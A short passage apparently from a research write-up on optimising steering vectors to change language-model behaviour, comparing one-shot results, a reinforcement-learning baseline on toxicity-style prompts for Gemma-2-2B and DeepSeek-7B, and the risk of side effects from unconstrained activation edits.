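The success of optimised vectors shows that changing behaviour does not require matching distributions. But the results varied widely with the training prompt, so they do not show that one example is reliably enough, and choosing a good vector takes further examples for validation. The optimised vectors also pointed in very different directions, even when they had similar effects.

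Direct optimisation also improves with more examples. On Gemma-2-2B, Rodríguez and colleagues' reinforcement learning baseline cut the flagged share on TET to 3.5% with 32 sentences and 1.7% with 1,024. On DeepSeek-7B, the figures were 5.1% and 2.0%. Reinforcement learning beat LinEAS on these prompts for all four models at both sample sizes, but its reward came from the same classifier that scored the results.

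Matching distributions may still help limit side effects. Optimising a vector only to raise the probability of one completion does not constrain activations to the range that later layers normally receive, so a team would need to add a penalty for large edits or test the vector on unrelated prompts.
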